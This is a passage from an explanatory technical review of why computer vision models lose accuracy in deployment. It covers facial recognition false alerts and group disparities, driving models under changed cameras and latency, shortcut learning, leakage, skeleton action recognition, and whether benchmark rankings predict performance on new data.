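Live recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and alerts officers to a possible match. In 2022, the 401 volunteers walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff, among crowds of 7,000 to 38,000 people per deployment. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested a newer program from Corsight on the recordings. The false alert rates below are for passers-by who are not on the watchlist. The laboratory measured these rates with a watchlist of 180,000 photographs, then scaled them down to match smaller, more realistic watchlists.

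| Threshold | Listed people recognised | False alerts, list of 18,000 | False alerts, list of 1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1 in 830 | 1 in 8,300 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 57,000 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 1 in 20,000 | under 1 in 100,000 |

The 11% of people missed at threshold 55 and NEC's 0.07% come from tests with different programs, galleries and thresholds, as well as different pictures, so the difference between them is not the benchmark-to-deployment gap. The earlier police test gives a fairer comparison because it used the same volunteers and nearly the same gallery. At a false positive rate of about 0.2%, the Cognitec program found 97.4% of people from good photographs, while the Corsight program found 89.3% from street video. Part of this 8-point difference may come from the programs rather than the pictures.

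At threshold 55, the program recognised 84% of the volunteers who passed the camera on Oxford Street on 7 July, 91% there a week later, and 93% at Piccadilly Circus on 28 July. The weather and the camera position may have caused this variation, but the volunteers also differed between days.

A real watchlist would probably produce more misses. All five days were sunny, the volunteers' watchlist photographs were taken on the day they walked past, and organisers asked them not to look down at their phones. A wanted person's police photograph may be ten years old, and the person may be trying to avoid the camera.

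Listed people, like falls, are rare, so many of the alerts can be false even at a low false alert rate. For a crowd of 38,000, a rate of 1 in 5,700 means about seven false alerts. If ten listed people also walked past, the program would give about nine correct alerts. With the shorter list, the same crowd would produce less than one false alert on average. Unlike raising the threshold, shortening a watchlist reduces false alerts without making the program miss more of the people who remain on it.

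### Who receives the false matches

The College of Policing, which sets professional standards for UK police, suggests a false alert rate below 1 in 1,000. At threshold 50 with 18,000 photographs, the Corsight program meets this target on average, with a rate of 1 in 1,900. The rate for Black women is about 1 in 375, so the National Physical Laboratory judged the program not equitable at that setting.

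At threshold 55 it judged the program equitable because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. But there were only seven false alerts, which came from three people, and that is too few to reveal a difference between groups unless it is very large. The result is better read as evidence of a low overall rate of false alerts than as evidence of equal treatment.

The National Physical Laboratory's 2023 test of an NEC program, on the same dataset, led to a similar conclusion. Computer Weekly reports that at a threshold of 0.60, with a watchlist of 10,000, one passer-by in 6,000 would set off a false alert, and the groups did not differ significantly. Lowering the threshold to 0.58 and 0.56 produced more false matches and a significant imbalance between groups, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. A small change in the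 threshold can thus determine whether a system passes such a test.

The make-up of the gallery matters too. NIST gives the example of a gallery with 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and a program that confuses two women once in 100,000 comparisons and two men once in 10 million. If it never confuses a woman with a man, then

- searches for women produce false matches at a rate of about 20,000 × 1/100,000 = 20%, and
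- searches for men do so at a rate of about 80,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 0.8%.

Women make up a fifth of the gallery in this example but receive far more of the false matches. Gaps between groups can be this large in real programs. At one fixed threshold, a program that NIST tested falsely matched different Nigerian women over 65 in about one in 72 comparisons, and different Polish men aged 20 to 35 in about one in 16,000.

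Programs differ greatly in how much their false positive rates vary between groups. NIST highlights one result in which East Asian women had about 200 times as many false positives as East European women, and another in which no group had more than three times the East European women's rate. The gallery contained about 3.4 times as many East Asian women as East European women. If false positives rise in proportion to the number of women from the same group in the gallery, the first program was still about 60 times as likely to confuse two East Asian women as two East European women in a single comparison.

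Large differences in false matches between groups appear even with well-lit portraits, so better cameras will not remove them. NIST attributes these differences to training data that lack diversity and to developers who did not train for equal error rates. Critics have faulted NIST for using pictures that are too good to represent real use. NIST replies that picture quality matters more for misses than for false matches. Poor pictures cause more misses, and they can affect some groups more, for instance when a camera underexposes dark skin. They may also widen or narrow the differences in false matches, depending on the program.

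The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests after false matches in the United States by March 2026. It also describes how the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters. Staff confronted or banned customers because of false matches, and searched an 11-year-old girl. Regulators barred the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. These cases do not give an error rate, since nobody knows how many searches took place or how many wrong matches went unreported, but they show that a human check does not always stop a false match from causing harm.

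### Driving models on unfamiliar images

A driving model uses camera images, and sometimes laser distance measurements, to plan the car's path for the next few seconds. Researchers test such models in two ways. In an open-loop test, the model plans from recorded journeys, and its plans don't affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the model drives a simulated or real car, so an early mistake changes every later image.

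*Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared two copies of the TransFuser model, one trained in the driving simulator CARLA and the other on real recordings. Both planned from real images of Singapore, Boston, Las Vegas and Pittsburgh. When the researchers darkened or compressed the images, the simulator-trained copy's plans changed 1.5 to 4.9 times as much as the other copy's. Its plans also differed from those it had made a moment earlier 8.6 to 10.3 times as much as the other copy's did.

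These figures measure how unsteady the plans are, not how many more crashes they would cause. They also may not hold for other designs. In a second pair, two copies of a model called UniAD, the simulator-trained copy was only 1.13 times as sensitive as the other, and random variation between runs was larger than this difference. The test is also limited because darkening an image by computer does not reproduce headlight glare or a wet road at night.

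Further training can repair much of the loss. After training on 20,000 frames from the target city, the gap in unsteadiness between the simulator-trained TransFuser and the real-data copy had shrunk by 75%. Its average distance from the human driver's path fell from 8.0 to 1.4 metres. But training on only 1,000 frames did harm, making the plans react 2.4 times as strongly to darkened images as before and 3.4 times as strongly to compressed ones. A developer who tracked only the distance from the driver's path would not have noticed this harm.

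Scores also vary from city to city. On a scale from 0 to 100 that combines safety, comfort and progress, the real-data TransFuser scored 76.8 in Singapore and 91.0 in Las Vegas. A simple network that received no images, only data such as the car's own speed, also scored lower in Singapore, with 52.9 against 78.9 in Las Vegas. Driving in the Singapore recordings is evidently harder whatever the quality of a model's vision, so TransFuser's lower score there doesn't show that its vision worked less well. Similarly, the less recognisable photographs in the rebuilt ImageNet were harder for models regardless of the quality of their vision.

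In the simulator, Huang and colleagues compared several models in six combinations of town and weather. For 13 of the 15 possible pairs of these environments, at least two models swapped places in the ranking. The best model in one environment may therefore not be the best in another.

### Narrower cameras and late plans

A new car's cameras often differ from the ones a driving model was trained with. Huang and colleagues simulated this by cropping the images and, separately, by lowering their resolution. For the same number of remaining pixels, cropping changed the models' plans 2.2 to 5.7 times as much as lowering the resolution did. This makes sense on a bend, where the place the car will reach in two seconds often lies outside the cropped image.

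The closed-loop results show that a performance measure can miss a safety problem. With the narrower view, a model called TCP covered about as much of its routes as before, but the share of routes on which it hit something rose from 7% to 40%. For another model, SimLingo, that share rose from zero to 20%. Both results come from a small number of simulated runs, so the exact increases are uncertain.

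A model can also perceive the road correctly but plan too late. The older models in the study took less than a tenth of a second per plan, while the newer, higher-scoring ones took between half a second and four seconds. When the researchers gave SimLingo 500 milliseconds per plan and repeated its last command whenever it was late, it collided on 80% to 90% of the routes. Extra training data does not fix this because it does not make the computer faster.

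Huang and colleagues then ran several models on a full-size car, with a safety driver at the controls. The route was 143 metres long with one right turn, and the car drove at no more than 4 metres a second. The factory camera's view was too narrow for any of the models, so the researchers added cameras with a wider view.

| Model | Benchmark score | Trips completed |
|---|---|---|
| DriveVA | 91.2 | 0 of 5 |
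| ReCogDrive | 90.4 | 0 of 5 |
| DriveVLA-W0 | 90.3 | 4 of 5 |
| LTF | 84.1 | 5 of 5 |
| LTF after training on local recordings | not scored | 0 of 2 |

The two models with the highest scores, DriveVA and ReCogDrive, never finished. Delay probably caused DriveVA's failures. The plan the car was following was typically based on an image 2.26 seconds old, and at full speed the car covers 9 metres in that time. Preparing and passing on images took almost a third of the time needed for each plan, and a laboratory timing of the model alone leaves this out. ReCogDrive missed the researchers' deadline by only 4 milliseconds, so its failures must have another cause.

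The last row shows that training on local recordings, the usual remedy, can be followed by better offline results but worse driving. After this training, LTF's plans were closer to the human driver's on recordings it had not seen, and the researchers found no problem in any of their offline checks. On the road, the car drifted out of its lane on both trips. The study used one car, a short route and a few trips per model, so it is too small to show how common such reversals are.

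### From perception errors to crashes

The models' errors in these tests cannot be converted directly into crashes per mile. Missing a pedestrian can be fatal at a crossing but may make no difference if the person is on the pavement. A car may also have other sensors that detect the pedestrian, or a driver who brakes in time.

In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which relies on cameras. The investigation followed four reported crashes in visibility reduced by conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian. The software requires a driver to supervise it, so human supervision also failed to prevent these crashes. Calculating a crash rate from these reports would also require the number of miles that cars using the software drove in similar conditions.

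Crash rates for fully automated cars look much better. Researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reported in 2025 that in 56.7 million miles of driving, its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. The company analysed its own cars, although US rules require it to report crashes to the government. The result does not apply to Tesla's software, because Waymo's cars also use radar and laser sensors and drive only in areas that the company has prepared for.

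Automated cars can have a low crash rate even if they perceive much less in fog. Fog makes up a small share of all driving, people also crash more often in it, and an operator can keep its cars off the road until it clears. A low average crash rate over millions of mostly clear miles is therefore little evidence of how safe a car is if it keeps driving in fog.

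## Why does accuracy fall on uncontrolled data?

Models score lower in use than on benchmarks for six main reasons. Curators remove hard cases from benchmarks, deployed cameras and software record scenes differently, and models learn shortcuts. Training can produce any of several models that score equally on the benchmark but differently on other data. Test scores are too high if the same people or images also appear in the training data, and images in deployment include classes the model has no label for. Several of these causes usually act together, so the most informative experiments change one and keep the rest fixed.

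### Hard cases that curation removes

ImageNet leaves out pictures on which its annotators' votes disagreed, and laboratories avoid hard cases by staging the scene. The NTU RGB+D clips, for example, show at most two people against a simple background, with little blocking the view. In *Revisiting Skeleton-based Action Recognition*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2021) found that their pose estimation program worked almost perfectly on these clips. It made errors on gymnastics videos when motion blurred the picture or the gymnast was in an unusual position.

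If both arms are visible in almost every training clip, training does not penalise a model that fails when an arm is hidden. *SocioGesture* (2026) tests how hidden joints affect accuracy on NTU RGB+D 60. Standard models scored about 94% on complete skeletons, but one model's accuracy fell to 27.9% when the researchers hid an arm. When they hid 60% of the joints at random, its accuracy fell to 2.5%, close to guessing among the dataset's 60 actions.

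The researchers then hid joints during training as well. One model trained this way scored at least 83.7% with an arm or both hands hidden, and 54.5% with 60% of the joints hidden. Accuracy on complete skeletons hardly changed, so the ordinary benchmark cannot show which models stay accurate when an arm is hidden. The improvement may be smaller in a real room, where pose estimation often assigns a hidden joint the wrong position instead of leaving it out.

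### Changes in the recording chain

Before an image reaches a model, it passes through a lens, a sensor, the camera's processing software and a compression step. A model can come to depend on details of this chain that people don't notice.

Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, placed five phones in front of a screen in a darkened room. The phones photographed the same pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks, and the same network labelled every photograph. Its accuracy was between 59% and 64% on every phone. But for 14% to 17% of the pictures, it labelled at least one phone's photograph correctly and another's incorrectly. Cidon and colleagues call this percentage "instability".

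Accuracy can hide instability because the network can make the same number of errors on two phones but on different pictures. If it classifies 7% of pictures correctly only on the first phone and another 7% correctly only on the second, its accuracy is the same on both, but 14% of the pictures are unstable. Predictions also varied on a single phone, where the network labeled two photographs of a water bottle, taken moments apart, as "water bottle" and "bubble".

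To find the source, Cidon and colleagues changed one step at a time.

| What differed | Instability |
|---|---|
| The whole phone | 14–17% |
| Image processing software | 14.1% |
| File format | 9.7% |
| JPEG compression quality | 7.6% |
| Processor and operating system | 0.6% |

The last figure dropped to zero when the phones read PNG files instead of JPEGs, so it probably came from how the phones decode JPEGs. The figure for image processing is less certain because the researchers could not fully access the phones' processing chips and compared two desktop programs instead.

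Further training can reduce this instability. After ordinary further training on photographs from a Samsung phone, instability between that phone and an iPhone was 7.2%. Training the network to respond similarly to matching photographs from both phones lowered it to 3.9%, or to 4.2% with only ten iPhone photographs per class. The network was small and designed for phones, and larger current models may be more consistent.

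Skeleton models also depend on pose estimation. Duan and colleagues trained MS-G3D, the graph network from the earlier YouTube tests, on gymnastics skeletons from a good pose estimation program. It scored 92.0% on skeletons from the same program and 79.3% on skeletons from a worse one. When they both trained and tested it on the worse program's skeletons, it scored 89.0%. The poorer quality of the skeletons therefore explains about 3 points of the 12.7-point loss, and the mismatch between training and test data explains the other 9.7.

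Switching to a better pose estimation program without retraining the action model could make the system less accurate, because the new skeletons would differ from those the model was trained on. The copy trained on the worse skeletons scored 87.9% on the better ones, about a point lower than on the worse ones.

Losing depth seems to matter less, as long as the model is retrained. On NTU RGB+D 60, MS-G3D scored 91.5% with the Kinect's 3D skeletons and 92.2% with 2D skeletons that Duan and colleagues estimated from ordinary video and consider cleaner than the Kinect's. For recordings with missing frames, Malzard and colleagues identify how regularly the remaining frames are spaced as a likely major cause of differences in model performance.

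### Shortcuts

Suppose a model has to tell ducks from hens. In 95% of the training images, ducks are on water and hens are on grass. The test images come from the same source, so the background matches the label in 95% of them too. The bird's shape alone gives the right answer 85% of the time.

| Model | Benchmark | Both birds equally common on water and grass |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only the background | 95% | 50% |
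| Uses only the shape | 85% | 85% |

The background model scores 10 points higher on the benchmark but 35 points lower where the background is uninformative. The benchmark contains evidence of the problem, because the background model gets every image with a misleading background wrong. But these are only 5% of the images, so they lower its accuracy by just five points.

Using both features does not necessarily help. Suppose each feature indicates only duck or hen, and their errors are independent. The background is right and the shape wrong in 0.95 × 0.15 = 14.25% of benchmark images. The reverse is true in 0.05 × 0.85 = 4.25%. When the two disagree, the background is more than three times as likely to be right, so the most accurate rule is to always follow it. Training for accuracy then does not reward using the shape. Real networks also respond to how strong the evidence from each feature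 is, so a very clear shape can outweigh the background, and most networks use some of both.

The chest X-ray models that learned to recognise the hospital used a shortcut of this kind. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect of backgrounds in ImageNet pictures, sorted into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and fish. Networks trained on pictures with the object removed were right about 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

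Xiao and colleagues also cut objects out and pasted them onto new backgrounds. A standard network trained on ImageNet scored 96.2% on the original pictures, 82.3% when each new background came from another picture of the same class, and 76.3% when the backgrounds came from random classes. Cutting and pasting therefore caused most of the 20-point loss, and the misleading backgrounds caused the remaining 6 points. For a network of the same design trained only on the nine classes, the misleading backgrounds caused a 14-point loss, and the researchers could not explain why the two networks differed.

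Video models rely on backgrounds too. In *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025) used clips in which a person performing one action was pasted onto the background of another, such as someone eating ice cream on a basketball court. A standard video network with 400 possible answers predicted the person's action in 11.7% of the clips and the background's action in 26.2%. There were no control clips with people pasted onto backgrounds from the same action class, so poor pasting may explain some of the errors, but it alone is unlikely to make the network predict the background's action so often.

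A larger model still chose the background's action more often than the person's. Zhou and colleagues gave two versions of InternVL3, a general-purpose model that accepts video, five possible answers per clip. The version with 8 billion parameters chose the person's action 40.3% of the time and the background's 48.8% of the time. The version with 78 billion parameters chose the person's action 45.7% of the time and the background's 48.4% of the time. Showing the model more frames improved both rates.

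When Zhou and colleagues trained and tested a network on people cut out of their surroundings, its accuracy on the mismatched clips rose from 9.6% to 23.3%, but its accuracy on ordinary clips fell from 49.9% to 23.5%. Someone on an ice rink is usually skating, so the background is useful where such associations hold. Developers have to judge whether they will hold where the model is used.

### Training runs that tie on the benchmark

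Suppose the bird's shape also gives the right answer 95% of the time. A model that uses the shape and one that uses the background would then get the same benchmark score. Which one training produces could depend on the network's random starting weights. On images where the background is uninformative, the model that uses the shape would score 95% and the one that uses the background 50%.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this situation underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. In the earlier example, relying on the background gave the best benchmark score, so successful training would favour it every time. When models instead tie on the benchmark, some training runs may already produce a good one, but developers need a different test to find it.

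D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of one network on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, to see how much results vary by chance. They tested the copies on ordinary pictures, on strongly distorted ones, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied settings. The standard deviation in the table shows how far a copy's accuracy typically was from the average.

| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
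|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The copies' accuracy varied far more on pixelated pictures than on ordinary ones, and their accuracy on ordinary pictures did not reliably predict which would do better on pixelated ones. But pixelation lowered accuracy by an average of 56 points, while the standard deviation between copies was only 2.4 points. In this experiment, underspecification therefore explains the differences between apparently equivalent models but very little of the drop in accuracy they all share.

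D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on images from a type of camera that was not in the training data. The copies' AUROCs varied more on these images than on the standard test. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a retrained version will behave like the old one on the hospital's camera, even if the developer used the same data and the test score is unchanged.

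### Leakage between training and test data

Leakage widens the gap between benchmark accuracy and accuracy in use by raising the benchmark score. It happens when information about the test examples reaches the model during training, for instance because the same person, site or video appears in both the training and test sets. The model can then score well by recognising someone's build or a particular room. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, describe leakage as a leading cause of errors in machine learning applications.

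The simplest form is a test image with a copy in the training set. If a share d of the test images have copies, the model gets all of those right, and its accuracy on the rest is a, then

benchmark score = d + (1 − d) × a.

*Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found images shared between the training and test sets of all seven popular datasets it examined. The effect on scores may still be small if few images are shared. If a model is 80% accurate on new images and labels every shared image correctly, it scores 82% when 10% of the test images are also in its training set, and 80.2% when 1% are.

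Having the same people in the training and test sets can matter more, because a random split of the clips can put almost every test participant in the training set as well. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) warns that this leakage is easy to miss because its symptoms, such as unusually high accuracy and few confusions between classes, look like success. Researchers can measure it by splitting the same dataset once by clip and once by person, then comparing the scores. NTU RGB+D's cross-subject split avoids this leakage.

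### Classes without a label

A standard classifier gets every input from an unlisted class wrong. If a share u of the inputs belong to unlisted classes, and the model's accuracy on the rest is a, its overall accuracy is (1 − u) × a. A model that is 90% accurate on its listed classes falls to 72% if a fifth of the inputs belong to unlisted ones, even though it recognises the listed classes as well as before. Training on more examples of the listed classes cannot recover this lost accuracy.

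Xia and colleagues point out that adding labels may not help a skeleton model distinguish actions that differ mainly in the object a person holds, such as drinking and making a phone call. To isolate the effect of actions missing from the model's labels, researchers can leave one action out of training, then test the model on it with the same people and cameras used in training.

### Do graph networks spread a bad joint's error?

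If the pose estimation program puts an elbow in the wrong place, a skeleton model cannot check the position against the video. Xia and colleagues argue that graph networks make such errors worse. These networks treat joints as points and bones as the links between them. Each layer replaces a joint's features with a weighted mix of its own and its neighbours', so an error in one joint spreads to its neighbours in the first layer and to their neighbours in the next.

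Suppose the elbow's position is wrong by 9 centimetres, and each layer simply averages a joint with the two next to it.

| | Hand | Wrist | Elbow | Shoulder | Collarbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input error | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| After one layer | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| After two layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Averaging spreads the error to more joints but shrinks it at the elbow, and the total stays at 9. A real network also applies learned weights, which could increase or reduce the harm. Most skeleton models combine all the joints before choosing an action, so the error would affect the chosen action even without links between joints.

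PoseC3D, the model that Duan and colleagues built, uses heatmaps instead. It draws each joint as a blurred spot, whose brightness at a distance r from the estimated position is

c × exp(−r² / 2σ²),

where c is the pose program's confidence and σ sets the width of the blur. If the estimate is wrong by one σ, the spot still has 61% of its peak brightness at the true position. If it is wrong by three σ, only 1% remains. Heatmaps can therefore soften small errors, but not large ones such as swapped legs. A joint with low confidence also produces a fainter spot.

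Xia and colleagues support their argument with results on Kinetics-Skeleton, where PoseC3D leads the graph networks by 10 to 14 points. But those networks used poorer skeletons. In Duan and colleagues' comparison, MS-G3D scored 38.0% with the poorer skeletons and 45.1% with the ones PoseC3D used. PoseC3D scored 46.0% using joints alone. So better skeletons account for about 7 of the 8 points between 38.0% and 46.0%, and the change of model accounts for only about 1.

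As in *SocioGesture*, much of MS-G3D's weakness on skeletons with missing joints came from training on complete ones. When Duan and colleagues removed one arm or leg joint from every frame of the gymnastics data, MS-G3D fell from 92.0% to 77.7%, while PoseC3D, which uses heatmaps, fell only from 92.4% to 91.5%. After training with missing joints, MS-G3D scored 90.6%, which removed most of the difference.

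*A New Adjacency Matrix Configuration in GCN-based Models for Skeleton-based Action Recognition* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct test of whether errors spreading along the skeleton's links are the main problem. It replaced the fixed links in five graph networks so that each joint connected only to itself. Accuracy on clean data changed by no more than a point. When joints were missing, a simpler network did only slightly better without the links. If spreading errors were the main problem, removing the links should have helped much more. The test is not decisive, because the network was also trained on skeletons with missing joints, whereas a deployed model may not have been trained on such errors.

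Evidence from a related task also counts against the simple version of the argument. *Rethinking Graph Convolution for 2D-to-3D Hand Pose Lifting* (2026) compares a graph network with an attention network, which can connect any joint to any other and adjusts the connections to each input. The attention network's advantage grew as the researchers added noise to the joint positions, reaching 20% at the highest noise level. Since attention also passes information between joints, graph networks may be weaker because their fixed links cannot give a noisy joint less weight.

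Marking unreliable joints in the model's input also helps. *Less is More* (2026) tested a skeleton model with eight joints missing for the whole clip. With a marker for each missing joint, the model scored 92.1% on the cross-view test. Instead filling each gap with a neighbouring joint's position, presented as real, lowered accuracy to 71.0%, and filling the gaps with zeros lowered it to 53.1%.

A graph network could use this information by giving uncertain joints less weight. Xia and colleagues described the idea as unexplored, but *RSC-GestureNet* (2026) has since used it in a model that recognizes traffic police gestures. These gestures depend mostly on the wrists and elbows, which blur or distance can easily hide in road videos.

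Pose errors clearly lower accuracy, but there is only weak evidence that the links between joints are the main reason. Experiments give stronger support to two other explanations, that models are trained on clean skeletons and that they treat wrong joint positions as real.

### Changing one factor at a time

Each cause calls for a different comparison.

| Suspected cause | Keep the same | Change |
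|---|---|---|
| Removed hard cases | Test clips and model design | Whether training includes hard cases |
| Recording chain | Scene and trained model | One camera or processing step |
| Shortcut | Person or object | Background, with a same-class control |
| Underspecification | Training data and settings | Random seed |
| Leakage | Dataset and model design | Whether the split is by clip or by person |
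| Unlisted classes | People and cameras | Whether training includes the action |

The most useful way to study a change in data source is to train one copy of the model on each source and test both copies on both sources. Duan and colleagues did this with skeletons from their two pose estimation programs, so their results can show whether accuracy fell because the skeletons were poor or because they were unfamiliar to the model.

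The separate effects need not add up to the total. In the phone experiment, the figures for image processing, file format and compression quality add up to 31%, about twice the instability between whole phones, partly because different steps can affect the same pictures. Conversely, a model might handle a blurred picture or a hidden arm alone but fail when both occur together, so developers also need to test likely combinations.

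Most published accuracy gaps cannot be used for these comparisons because several factors change at once, as between NTU RGB+D and Kinetics-Skeleton. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that few papers change only one variable at a time, and that their own ranking of causes assumes comparable label spaces and one dominant cause per gap.

The causes are hard to separate, partly because researchers mostly work with public datasets that differ in cameras, participants and labels. Nobody can repeat a real accident with a different camera, but researchers can film a staged fall with a Kinect and a household camera at the same time. This would separate the effect of the camera from the effect of how people move.

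## Does a higher benchmark score predict a better model in deployment?

Someone choosing between finished models often has only their benchmark scores to go by. Even if the models lose accuracy in use, picking the one with the highest score works as long as it is still the best in deployment. In many cases it is, but there are important exceptions.

### The case for ranking by benchmark

Miller and colleagues provide the strongest evidence in favour of benchmarks. They tested more than 3,000 trained models, from simple methods such as nearest neighbours to large neural networks, on held-out data from the training source and on data from a different source. When they plotted each model's accuracy on one against its accuracy on the other, the models fell almost exactly on a line for many pairs of datasets, a pattern researchers now call "accuracy on the line".

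The line is straight only after a probit transform, written Φ⁻¹, which stretches the accuracy scale near its ends. The transform converts an accuracy into the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. Going from 98% to 99% accuracy halves a model's errors, while going from 50% to 51% hardly changes them. Both are gains of one percentage point, but on the probit scale the first is about 11 times as large as the second.

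The table shows how well a line fits on the probit scale. R² is the share of the variation in the models' results on the new data that the line explains. It equals 1 when every model lies exactly on the line.

| Original data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Rebuilt ImageNet test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same ten classes, pictures from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
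| Wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in other places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in other places | 63 | 0.536 |

The satellite result is the most relevant to deployment, because the new images come from later years and the score is each model's accuracy in its worst region of the world, usually Africa. The models had to recognise 62 kinds of building and land use. When a model was trained for longer or on more images from the same source, its benchmark accuracy and its accuracy on the new images changed together, following the same linear trend.

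A high R² is easier to achieve when the models range from very poor to very good, so it does not guarantee that the best models keep their order on a new test. On the rebuilt ImageNet, however, their order was also stable. In one version of that test, which used only pictures that most annotators had recognised, Recht and colleagues found that none of the 13 best models moved by more than one place.

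### What the line predicts

Suppose that models for some task follow the line

probit(OOD accuracy) = 0.9 × probit(benchmark accuracy) − 0.4.

A benchmark accuracy of 80% has a probit of 0.84. The line gives 0.9 × 0.84 − 0.4 = 0.36, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 64%. A benchmark accuracy of 90% has a probit of 1.28, which the line converts to 0.75, or about 77%. The second model is still better, and its lead has grown from 10 points to 13, but both models are much less accurate than they were on the benchmark.

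Nobody can predict how far accuracy will fall from benchmark scores alone. If the last number in the equation were −1.0 instead of −0.4, the same two models would score about 40% and 56%. To find the line, someone has to score several models on labelled data from the place of use. Without those scores, a buyer who trusts the ranking still can't tell whether the best model is good enough.

### Why models fall on a line

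Miller and colleagues describe a simple setting in which such a line must appear. Examples from two classes form round clouds of points centred at μ and −μ, each with spread σ. A linear classifier separates the classes by their position along a unit vector θ. Its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ/σ), so its probit accuracy is θ·μ/σ.

In the new data, the centre μ becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and the spread becomes γσ. The classifier's new probit accuracy is

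(α/γ) × (old probit accuracy) + (β/γσ) × (θ·Δ).

When the data have many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given θ, so the last term is close to zero and all the classifiers lie on one line with slope α/γ.

The argument assumes that the change in the data is unrelated to what the models learned. If the change affects a feature they rely on, such as the background behind a bird, the last term remains. Models that rely more on that feature lose more accuracy, and a model with a lower benchmark score can end up more accurate than they are.

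### Tissue slides from another hospital

The linear trend between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on new data does not hold on Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from chance level to 95% at a new hospital. Each example is a small patch cut from an image of lymph node tissue. The training patches come from three hospitals and the new ones from a fourth, which stains and scans its slides differently.

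Miller and colleagues found that this spread remained after they averaged each model's results over ten training runs, so random starting weights do not fully explain it. Pretraining on ImageNet did not make the benchmark more predictive. Strong data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, reduced the spread but did not remove it.

Some of the spread may come from the dataset having few independent examples. The roughly 300,000 training patches come from only 30 slides, and the 85,000 patches from the new hospital come from 10. Patches from one slide look alike, so a model that handles one slide's staining badly may get thousands of patches wrong. When Miller and colleagues imitated this repetition with CIFAR-10 pictures, having few distinct test pictures increased the variation far more than having few distinct training pictures. More slides from the new hospital might therefore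 reduce the spread, but the benchmark probably still could not rank the models.

### When better scores go with worse results

On Camelyon17, a higher benchmark score can coincide with lower accuracy at the new hospital. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks trained on the dataset and retrained only the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. In nearly all of them, more passes slightly raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered accuracy at the new hospital.

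In-distribution accuracy varied little, so Teney and colleagues also trained groups of 24 classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features as each other. The in-distribution accuracy of these classifiers varied much more. As it rose, accuracy at the new hospital first rose and then fell.

Earlier researchers could easily miss this downward trend because they mostly compared fully trained models. The trend disappeared when Teney and colleagues plotted only the classifiers trained for ten passes and put all ten networks on one graph. Developers who always keep the version with the highest in-distribution score miss it too, because they discard the versions that might work better elsewhere.

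Teney and colleagues found inverse relationships between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data in four of five further datasets, some stronger than others. They acknowledge that it is hard to estimate how common such cases are. The trade-off is also not fixed, since the best published methods for Camelyon17 beat all of the team's classifiers at both the old hospitals and the new one.

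Training on wrong labels can produce an inverse relation. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world partly predicted the label. They gave each image a wrong label with probability 0.5, then tested the networks on images without this artificial link.

Among networks that had memorised every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse on the new images. When the labels were correct, networks with higher in-distribution accuracy did better on the new images, even though the misleading link was still there. The relation was also positive, but weaker, when training with wrong labels stopped before the networks had memorised them all.

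To memorise a mislabelled picture, a network has to use incidental details, which Sanyal and colleagues call nuisance features, because the picture's real content matches a different label. These details do little harm while the data stay the same, but they can mislead the network when the data change. In a simulation with linear models, adding training data with the same share of wrong labels raised in-distribution accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy.

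The experiment used 50% label noise, much more than developers would normally accept, so it shows that noise can reverse the ranking but not that it usually does. For a buyer, the warning sign is a model that fits its training labels perfectly when many of those labels are doubtful.

### Choosing a model to train further

Developers also use benchmark scores to choose a pretrained model to fine-tune on their own data. This is a different use of the score, because the model is trained on data from the new source before it is tested there.

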